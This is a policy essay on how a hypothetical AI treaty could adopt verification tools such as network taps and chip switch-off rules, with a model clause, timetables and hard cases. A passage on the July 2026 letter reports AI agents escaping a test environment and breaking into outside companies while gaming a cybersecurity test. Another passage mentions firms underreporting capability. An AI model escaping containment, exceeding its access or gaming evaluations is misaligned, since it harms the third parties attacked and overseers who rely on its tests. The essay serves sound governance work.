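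In an appendix, the researchers describe a more gradual path, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The two countries would begin with declarations and research on verification, then exchange confidential information about important AI systems and data centres. In a third stage they would test methods for checking chip use while negotiating the limits, and the full agreement would follow. This path would make the switch-off rule less alarming because governments would know from trials how often inspectors were likely to invoke it.

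### How the earlier draft shared out the votes

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It contains almost the same rules on switching off chips and halting production, but it distributes power very differently. Its drafters say they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law.

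| | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| New verification methods | A majority of the Council approves them | The technical body sets them, subject to either power's veto |
| Urgent changes after 30 days | Continue if a majority approves | Continue if both powers approve |
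| Medium-sized training run, no reply from officials | Approved after 30 days, unless officials ask for more time | May not begin |
| Amendment of the main text | No party may reject it | Council members decide by consensus |
| Review conference | Every three years | Every three years |

Under the earlier draft, a quorum is ten members, so six votes could be enough to approve a new method. The ten elected states could also outvote all five permanent members. These rules make adoption much easier, but the United States and China would be very unlikely to let six other governments decide which instruments go into their data centres. The veto in the later draft is a realistic concession, although it lets one government block a tool that every other party wants.

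Amendments are harder to adopt under the earlier draft. One-third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and all parties must then accept it. Another paragraph, however, treats a change as approved if the Council recommends it and no party rejects it within 90 days. This counts silence as consent, which does not fit well with the first paragraph, since that seems to require each state's active consent. The second procedure resembles the test-ban treaty's procedure for technical changes, except that a single objection defeats the change, whereas under the test-ban treaty an objection sends the matter to a conference that can outvote the objector.

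The drafts also differ on what happens when officials fail to answer a request to train a medium-sized model. Under the earlier draft, a request is approved if officials don't answer within 30 days, though they can extend that period without limit. The later draft requires written approval at the site from both American and Chinese inspectors. Delay therefore hurts the developer, as it hurts a chip owner under the switch-off rule.

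### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments have negotiated one treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States signed that day. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members, and had not done so by the end of 2025.

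The convention requires each party to manage the risks that AI poses to human rights, but it does not provide for inspectors or a list of approved tools. Article 23, which sets up a Conference of the Parties, is its nearest equivalent to an adoption clause. The Conference is to help governments exchange information on significant legal, policy or technological developments, and to consider possible additions or amendments to the convention. It may also recommend how to interpret and apply the text. Under Article 24, each party must report to the Conference on implementation within two years of joining and periodically after that.

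This is roughly a duty to examine, since the Conference could study and recommend a new way to test AI systems but no government would have to use it. Making the method compulsory would probably require an amendment, which enters into force only when every party has accepted it. The convention also excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Even a strong adoption clause would therefore not have covered many of the data centres that rivals would most want to check.

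### Europe's attempt to wait for standards

The European Union came closer to a readiness trigger in its own law. The AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. Companies were to show compliance mainly by following technical standards, which European standards bodies were supposed to finish in 2025. The standards fell behind schedule, but the first of these requirements were due to apply on 2 August 2026.

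On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the AI Act's high-risk rules start only after it confirmed that adequate standards or other compliance tools were available. Companies would then have six months to prepare systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, or 12 months if the AI was part of a regulated product. If the Commission made no decision, the rules would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

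If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the tools were ready, the rules for hiring software would have started six months later, on 1 September 2027. If it had waited until that September, the six months would have ended in March 2028, so the fixed date in December 2027 would have applied instead. Like the shipping industry's rule on cleaner fuel, the proposal allowed a limited delay and set the latest date in advance.

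In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, enacted a law that delays the rules until the two later dates and drops the readiness decision. Companies and regulators can plan for known dates, whereas under the proposal they might have had only six months' warning. The Commission also no longer has to decide what counts as "adequate", which would have led to lobbying and perhaps lawsuits.

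The disadvantage is that if the standards are late again, companies would have to comply without them or legislators would have to pass another delay. The EU could pass a delay by ordinary legislation, but the parties to a treaty might need unanimous consent.

### A study, then perhaps a requirement

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would start by requiring location verification for advanced AI chips and leave other tools for later. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House the same month. As introduced, the Act would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to require that the chips have this capability before companies export them.

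The Secretary would also have a year to assess further mechanisms, including ways to resist tampering and to check what work a chip is doing. The assessment would have to cover their cost, reliability and possible security flaws. If the Secretary found additional mechanisms appropriate, exporters would have to add them within two years of the assessment's end.

This clause specifies several things that treaties often leave out: who studies the tools, what the study covers, who decides and when a positive decision takes effect. Its weakness is the word "appropriate". A Secretary who disliked the cost could decide that nothing more was needed, which would leave location checks as the only requirement.

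The bill is also one country's export rule, so foreign buyers would have no part in choosing or testing a mechanism that reports on them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. If the United States installs a mechanism on its own, engineers gain experience with it on real chips, but China may be less willing to trust the same mechanism in a treaty.

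### The July letter and the talks with China

Pressure for an agreement grew in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to score better on a cybersecurity test. The incident led OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said developers might have to pace their work so that society could adapt.

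A week after the disclosure, AI company employees published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Their main concern was that AI increasingly does AI research itself, while competition keeps companies and countries from slowing down alone.

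Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter's signatories ask for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. Their request therefore resembles a duty to develop tools with no duty to adopt them. They did not propose who should judge whether a tool works or what governments should do once one does. Fortune found the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped people from rival companies to sign the letter.

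The Institute for Progress (IFP) tried to make the request more definite by proposing thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that could cause severe harm. If a company crossed one, policy would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. IFP also wants a US government centre and industry to lead a consortium that would build test sites, run prize competitions and construct a fully verifiable data centre. The United States could start all of this before reaching an agreement with anyone.

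An agreement would need China's participation. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In its account, China stressed keeping AI under human control.

A dialogue and an incident channel correspond to the early stages in Scher and colleagues' appendix, and neither obliges either government to allow sensors or share test results. If the two governments used the dialogue to prepare verification measures, as IFP suggests, their engineers would have a reason to start testing tools together. IFP also wants joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities.

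### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise in steps. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going past each one. In a short commentary that shares OpenAI's title, Downes (2026), a Canadian researcher on online learning, called the idea a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

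Downes's criticism is fair if companies can raise the limits whenever they like. But under OpenAI's proposal, a limit stays in place until someone shows that the safeguards are good enough. Scher and colleagues' switch-off rule also restricts developers when there is doubt, but the doubt is about whether inspectors can tell what chips are doing, rather than whether developers can understand and monitor their models. A company could have excellent safeguards and still leave its rivals unable to check whether it had stayed below the limit.

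Pachocki had suggested defining the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If a model gives the correct next word a typical probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 2.08 in this example. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid models with a perplexity below a certain value.

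Perplexity has an advantage over the computing limits in the two draft treaties because it also reflects gains from more efficient training methods, which let a developer build a better model with the same computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who made this point but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

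Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which its chief science officer published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it does not measure reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Companies could easily game a limit on loss. The limit would also push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

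In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated this gap using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of ability rose about 52 per cent as fast as those of leading models (likely range 35 to 75 per cent). If that held for the most advanced models under a limit, a year's progress would take about 23 months (range 16 to 34). Ivanov warns that the result may not hold under a limit, because companies would change their methods.

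Checking the limit would be a verification problem of its own. An inspector would need access to the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and a secret set of test texts that all companies used in the same way. In most AI tests, companies have a reason to make their models look better than they are, but a company close to this limit would have a reason to make its model look worse, perhaps by handing over an older version. The inspector would therefore also need proof that the model under test was the one the company had gone on to develop.

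## Which devices would work in an AI treaty

Most sites covered by an AI agreement would belong to companies, so its parties would have to pass laws requiring owners to admit inspectors and install sensors. Some countries already do this in other industries. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Their draft agreement leaves AI chips in private hands.

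Owners also replace their chips only every few years, so a tool that works only on new chips spreads slowly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that delay increases the number of chips without built-in checks, and that major design changes could take several years to reach production. If makers sold 5 million chips a year, each year of delay would add 5 million chips without these checks, which might stay in use for four years. Network taps and power sensors avoid much of this problem because owners can fit them to existing chips. However, Baker and colleagues note that the strongest taps need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

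Training methods change quickly too. Ansari cites research in which developers spread large training runs over connections with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. A tool that detects training by its heavy network traffic could therefore become unreliable before the chips it monitors wear out. This means an AI treaty needs much shorter deadlines than older treaties had.

Secrets are harder to protect in an AI treaty than in a missile treaty. Inspectors can count missiles without learning how they work, but the computers they would inspect under an AI treaty may hold a company's best model, its customers' data and military work. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off, in which states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure.

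The number of parties is the least certain condition. An agreement might start with the United States and China alone and later expand to dozens of states. A consensus rule could work between two governments but would become a serious obstacle as more joined.

### What carries over from other treaties

| Device | What carries over | What does not | What to alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to examine new methods (test-ban treaty) | An open list of possible methods | Adoption by amendment, which could outlast a generation of chips | Add test dates and a quicker decision |
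| Duty to keep up with technology (nuclear safeguards) | Technical staff can introduce tools without asking each state | Reliance on an established inspectorate, which AI lacks | Create the staff and define which sites and data they may examine |
| Equipment list (chemical convention, Open Skies) | The host checks only that a device matches its approved description | Years of talks over each item, as with the Open Skies cameras | Set decision deadlines and cover software updates |
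| Start date (chemical plant inspections, ship fuel) | The duty begins unless enough parties vote to stop it | Confidence that the method will be ready | Tie the duty to a test result and add a backstop |
| Tacit acceptance (shipping) | Silence counts as consent | Foreign port inspections, which make opting out pointless | Replace the opt-out with a narrow exception |
| Review conference (nuclear and biological treaties) | A regular occasion to reconsider limits | Five-year gaps and package deals | Meet more often and decide on tools separately |
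| Expert group (seismic monitoring) | Rival scientists accept results they produced together | Natural test signals and two decades of preparation | Stage violations and set a reporting date |
| Switch-off rule (AI drafts) | Owners gain from having a working tool | Sudden, complete shutdowns | Switch chips off in steps |

A duty to examine and a review conference would achieve least on their own, since governments can fulfil both without adopting anything. A start date is much stronger, but it worked for ship fuel because refineries already knew how to make the fuel. For AI, the better choice is a date on which owners install the tool if it has passed its tests, or accept a substitute if it has not.

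### A model clause

Suppose 20 states agree to ban training runs of more than 10^27 arithmetic operations. Two large powers own most of the chips. The agreement takes effect on 1 January 2028, and from that day inspectors may visit declared data centres and count their chips. Its adoption clause reads:

> 1. Annex A describes what a verification tool must show. Any Party may propose such a tool. No tool may disable or control a chip.
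>
> 2. Testers from both Parties named in Annex B and from a third Party shall begin joint trials within two months of a proposal and publish their report within twelve months of it. Annex C sets the pass marks and the date for each step. If a Party does not provide testers, equipment or access on time, the others shall continue without it. The proposer may repair a tool that fails and submit it again.
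>
> 3. A tool that passes becomes approved two months after the report, unless seven Parties, or both Parties named in Annex B, object in writing.
>
> 4. Each Party shall ensure that owners install an approved tool within twelve months at every declared site with 10,000 or more chips.
>
> 5. If no approved tool is in use at these sites on 1 March 2030, then until one is: (a) inspectors shall be present at each site day and night; and (b) owners shall keep 10 per cent of the chips at each site switched off, rising by 10 percentage points every six months to a maximum of 50 per cent. If any Party has missed a date under this Article, (b) applies only to such Parties, at twice the rate.
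>
> 6. Approval lasts two years. Testers shall begin renewal trials nine months before it ends. If two testing teams reproduce a serious flaw, approval stops. Paragraph 5 applies 30 days after any approval stops or ends without renewal.
>
> 7. A Party may keep an approved tool out of sites that together hold no more than 1 per cent of its declared chips. At these sites it shall accept a substitute from Annex D.

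Here Annex A requires a tool to detect, within 30 days, any training run that uses 10,000 or more chips at a site. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, 100,000 H100 chips would take about 117 days to perform 10^27 operations. The threshold for one site is well below 100,000 because ten sites with 10,000 chips each could share such a run. Detection within 30 days would leave the other parties almost three months to respond.

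Some candidate devices may already be in use before the treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that location checks and similar tools for exported chips could serve as trials for later AI agreements. These tools detect violations but do not enforce the rules themselves. Paragraph 1 also separates detection from enforcement, because a government will accept a foreign sensor more readily than a foreign off switch. Scher and colleagues' draft, by contrast, allows mechanisms that can disable chips remotely.

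Under paragraph 2, governments publish the pass marks before anyone knows the results, but the testers keep secret which runs are staged violations. Harack and colleagues similarly recommend combining open infrastructure with secret test content.

The objection rule in paragraph 3 puts the burden on opponents. If each of the 20 parties had an independent 10 per cent chance of objecting, they would block a tool only about 1 per cent of the time, usually because both large powers objected. If any single party could block it, the figure would be 88 per cent. In an agreement between two states, the drafters would have to choose between letting one objection block a tool, which gives each side a veto, and requiring two, which in effect leaves the decision to the joint test.

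The backstop in paragraph 5 has to be something that inspectors can check without the missing tool, such as whether chips are switched off. Cutting the training limit in half would not work, because inspectors who cannot verify a limit of 10^27 operations cannot verify a lower one either. Constant presence would require a large staff, however, because keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people. Two posts at each of 200 sites would require 2,000 inspectors.

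The exception in paragraph 7 is for military and intelligence sites. A country with 5 million chips could exempt 1 per cent of them, or 50,000, which is enough to complete a forbidden run in about 234 days. Annex D could therefore limit an exempt site to a quarter of its full electrical power, measured at a substation outside the fence. If computing fell in proportion to power, the same run would take more than two and a half years. Scher and colleagues also provide for different checks at sensitive sites, but warn that other parties may see them as unfair. Setting the same percentage for every party reduces that risk, though the large powers would still exempt far more chips than the others.

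### The timetable

A party might propose a system of network taps on the day the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that fitting mechanisms to chips that inspectors already track would take one to two years, so installing the taps in twelve months would be at the optimistic end of that range. Cankaya aims to do it in weeks or months with parts already on sale, and wants the system to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors.

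| Step | Months needed | Tool on time | Tool late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 0 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 |
| Preparation ends | 2 | 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2028 |
| Testers publish their report | 10 | 1 January 2029 (pass) | 1 January 2029 (fail) |
| Maker finishes repairs | 6 | Not needed | 1 July 2029 |
| Testers publish a second report | 7 | Not needed | 1 February 2030 (pass) |
| Objection period ends | 2 | 1 March 2029 | 1 April 2030 |
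| Owners finish installation | 12 | 1 March 2030 | 1 April 2031 |
| Total | | 26 months | 39 months |

If the tool is on time, owners finish installing it on the day the backstop would have begun, so no chips have to go idle. The schedule has no slack, so a cautious drafter might add three months. Testing is also nearly continuous. Approval expires on 1 March 2031, a year after installation, so renewal trials start in June 2030.

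In the late case, suppose the first trials show that the taps leak secrets. The report gives governments 14 months to recruit inspectors before the backstop begins. Owners then keep 10 per cent of their chips switched off from March 2030, 20 per cent from September and 30 per cent in March 2031. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip and a working life of four years, this wastes about $1.4 billion for every million chips at the affected sites, or roughly 4 per cent of their price, not counting lost business.

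Both cases assume that engineers have finished developing the tool by 2028. If it needs two more years, a party proposes it in January 2030 and owners finish installing it in March 2032, just as the switched-off share reaches 50 per cent. Such a delay is plausible for some tools. Scher and Thiergart estimated a lead time of one to three years for adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the same range for a simpler enclosure that would only reveal tampering, and estimates that the work would take two to ten person-years. A few engineers could therefore do much of this work before governments sign a treaty.

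### The same tool under a test-ban clause

Suppose instead that the 20 states had copied the test-ban treaty's clause, so nobody had to run a trial. Assume they run one anyway and the tool passes on 1 January 2029, as before.

Eleven parties must first support an amendment conference, which meets on 1 April 2029. If 15 states vote in favour, five abstain and none votes against, all 15 must ratify. If each independently has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying within two years, the probability that all 15 do is about 46 per cent. If they do, the amendment takes effect on 1 May 2031 and owners finish installing the taps on 1 May 2032.

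That is 26 months later than under the model clause. The test results would be more than three years old by then, and many of the chips used in the trials would be near retirement. If the tool had failed its first trial, no party would have had to arrange another. Meanwhile, data centres would operate at full capacity with occasional inspections.

One clear advantage of the test-ban version is that governments would sign it more readily, because any of them could block a tool it disliked without losing anything.

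### Four hard cases

#### A party stalls the tests

One of the large powers fears that the taps would expose work it wants to hide, so it appoints its testers late and holds equipment at customs. The other testers continue without it. Because it missed the deadlines, it can be required to switch off its own chips, and nobody has to prove its motive. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, which is easier to establish than secret training.

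The penalty has to cost more than the party gains from delay. Suppose the power has a million chips at large sites and thinks each month without taps is worth $100 million. Keeping 10 per cent of the chips off would cost about $65 million a month, so a six-month delay would still be profitable. The double rate in paragraph 5 would raise the cost to about $130 million a month, which is more than the power would gain. A government planning a major violation might accept even that cost, but it would have inspectors in the building and fewer chips to work with.

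A party can also stall without missing a deadline by reporting doubtful flaws in the tool. The side with fewer chips may want the tool to fail, because a 10 per cent switch-off takes more chips from its rival. The testers should count a flaw only if a second team reproduces it, in the first trials as well as later. With that rule in Annex C, the clause protects against delay, but not against a power that openly refuses the tool, the inspectors and the switch-off. In that case, the other parties would at least know about the refusal and could lift their own limits or leave the treaty.

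#### Someone breaks the tool after adoption

Suppose that in October 2030 researchers publish an attack that lets an owner feed false records to the taps. Two teams reproduce it, approval of the taps stops, and the backstop begins 30 days later. In that time 100,000 chips could complete about a quarter of a forbidden run. That gap is tolerable if inspectors are ready to return, so the parties would have to keep trained staff in reserve or approve a second tool that works differently.

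Good design can make a complete failure less likely. In Cankaya's system, several simple devices from different supply chains record the same traffic and check one another's results. Ansari argues that governments should expect only that tampering will leave evidence inspectors can find later, not that hardware will be impossible to tamper with. The clause works once a flaw is public, but if a government finds a flaw and keeps it secret, the only safeguards under the clause are the renewal trials and whatever inspectors notice on their visits.

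#### One party makes the hardware that the other must install

A government has good reason to distrust a sensor built by its rival. Among threats from states, Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture more serious than attacks on single chips, because it could affect a whole production run. Cankaya would treat any digital device as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the side relying on it had made it.

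For network taps, each side can build its own recorder. A passive splitter divides the light in a fibre-optic cable so that both recorders receive a copy of the traffic. The host also receives a copy of everything the other side's device sends out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device of this kind. Annex C could rule out any tool that requires one side to trust the other's processor.

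With that condition, the clause works for taps and power meters but excludes on-chip mechanisms that only one country can supply. Most of the 18 smaller states could not build their own recorders either, but they could install one from each large power and compare the results, which would protect them unless the two powers colluded. Annex C also needs a delivery date for suppliers, because a supplier could otherwise ship late and make the other side miss its installation date.

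#### The tool reveals secrets

Suppose a company finds that the taps have exposed a valuable training method. Under paragraph 6, two teams must reproduce the leak before approval stops, and the taps might go on leaking for weeks in the meantime. As drafted, the clause fails here. It needs an emergency stop:

> 8. A Party that presents evidence of a leak may disconnect the tool at the affected site for up to 30 days, provided that inspectors are present from the moment of disconnection.

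A dishonest party could invent a leak to disconnect the taps, so the drafters should allow only one such stop per site each year. During a 30-day stop, inspectors in the building could not see exactly what the chips were computing, but 100,000 chips could not finish a forbidden run in that time. Nobody can take back what a rival has learned from a leak, so the secrecy trials before adoption matter more than any later remedy. The parties could also set up a fund to compensate owners.

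### Arguments against the clause

Critics could say that promising a future tool gives governments an excuse for weak checks now, because a minister who opposes inspections can point to the taps due in 2030. Some useful measures need no new technology, and the treaty should require them from the first day. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, for example, parties update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with relatively little preparation, but they are unsure how well these would work against a determined state.

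The criticism still has merit, because parties to the hypothetical agreement would have little evidence of compliance for the first 26 months. Anyone who thinks one violation in that period could be catastrophic should prefer the reverse order, which would require resident inspectors and idle chips from the first day and relax those requirements once the tool works. That would be safer, but fewer governments would sign.

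The most serious objection seems to be that automatic duties could also deter governments from joining. Most of the states that wanted a veto over new nuclear inspection techniques have stayed out of the Additional Protocol. The annexes limit what a tool may do, and the exception protects the most sensitive sites, but the United States or China might still refuse to be bound by a test result. The drafters could then give each of them a veto in paragraph 3 and keep the backstop. A power that vetoed every tool would still be subject to inspectors and idle chips, which would give it a reason to accept a tool eventually. If both powers also rejected the backstop, they would have to limit the agreement to what inspectors could check when it was signed.

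A simpler alternative is to sign a two-year agreement and negotiate the next one with better verification tools. Legislators would see each tool before approving it, and negotiators would not have to guess in 2028 what engineers will build by 2030. Lawmakers sometimes have good reasons to prefer simplicity. For example, the European Union chose fixed dates for its AI rules hoping for more clarity, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

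Early renegotiation would probably work better for two governments that have no tool close to trials. But every renewal reopens the limits along with the tools, and a government that has moved ahead in AI may no longer want limits. If each government independently had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing at each renewal, the agreement would have about a 53 per cent chance of surviving three renewals. With 20 parties, it would have only about a 12 per cent chance of surviving the first. The parties could instead renegotiate the training limit every two years and let the testing of tools continue on its own schedule. If the talks failed, the old limit and the approved tools would stay in force.
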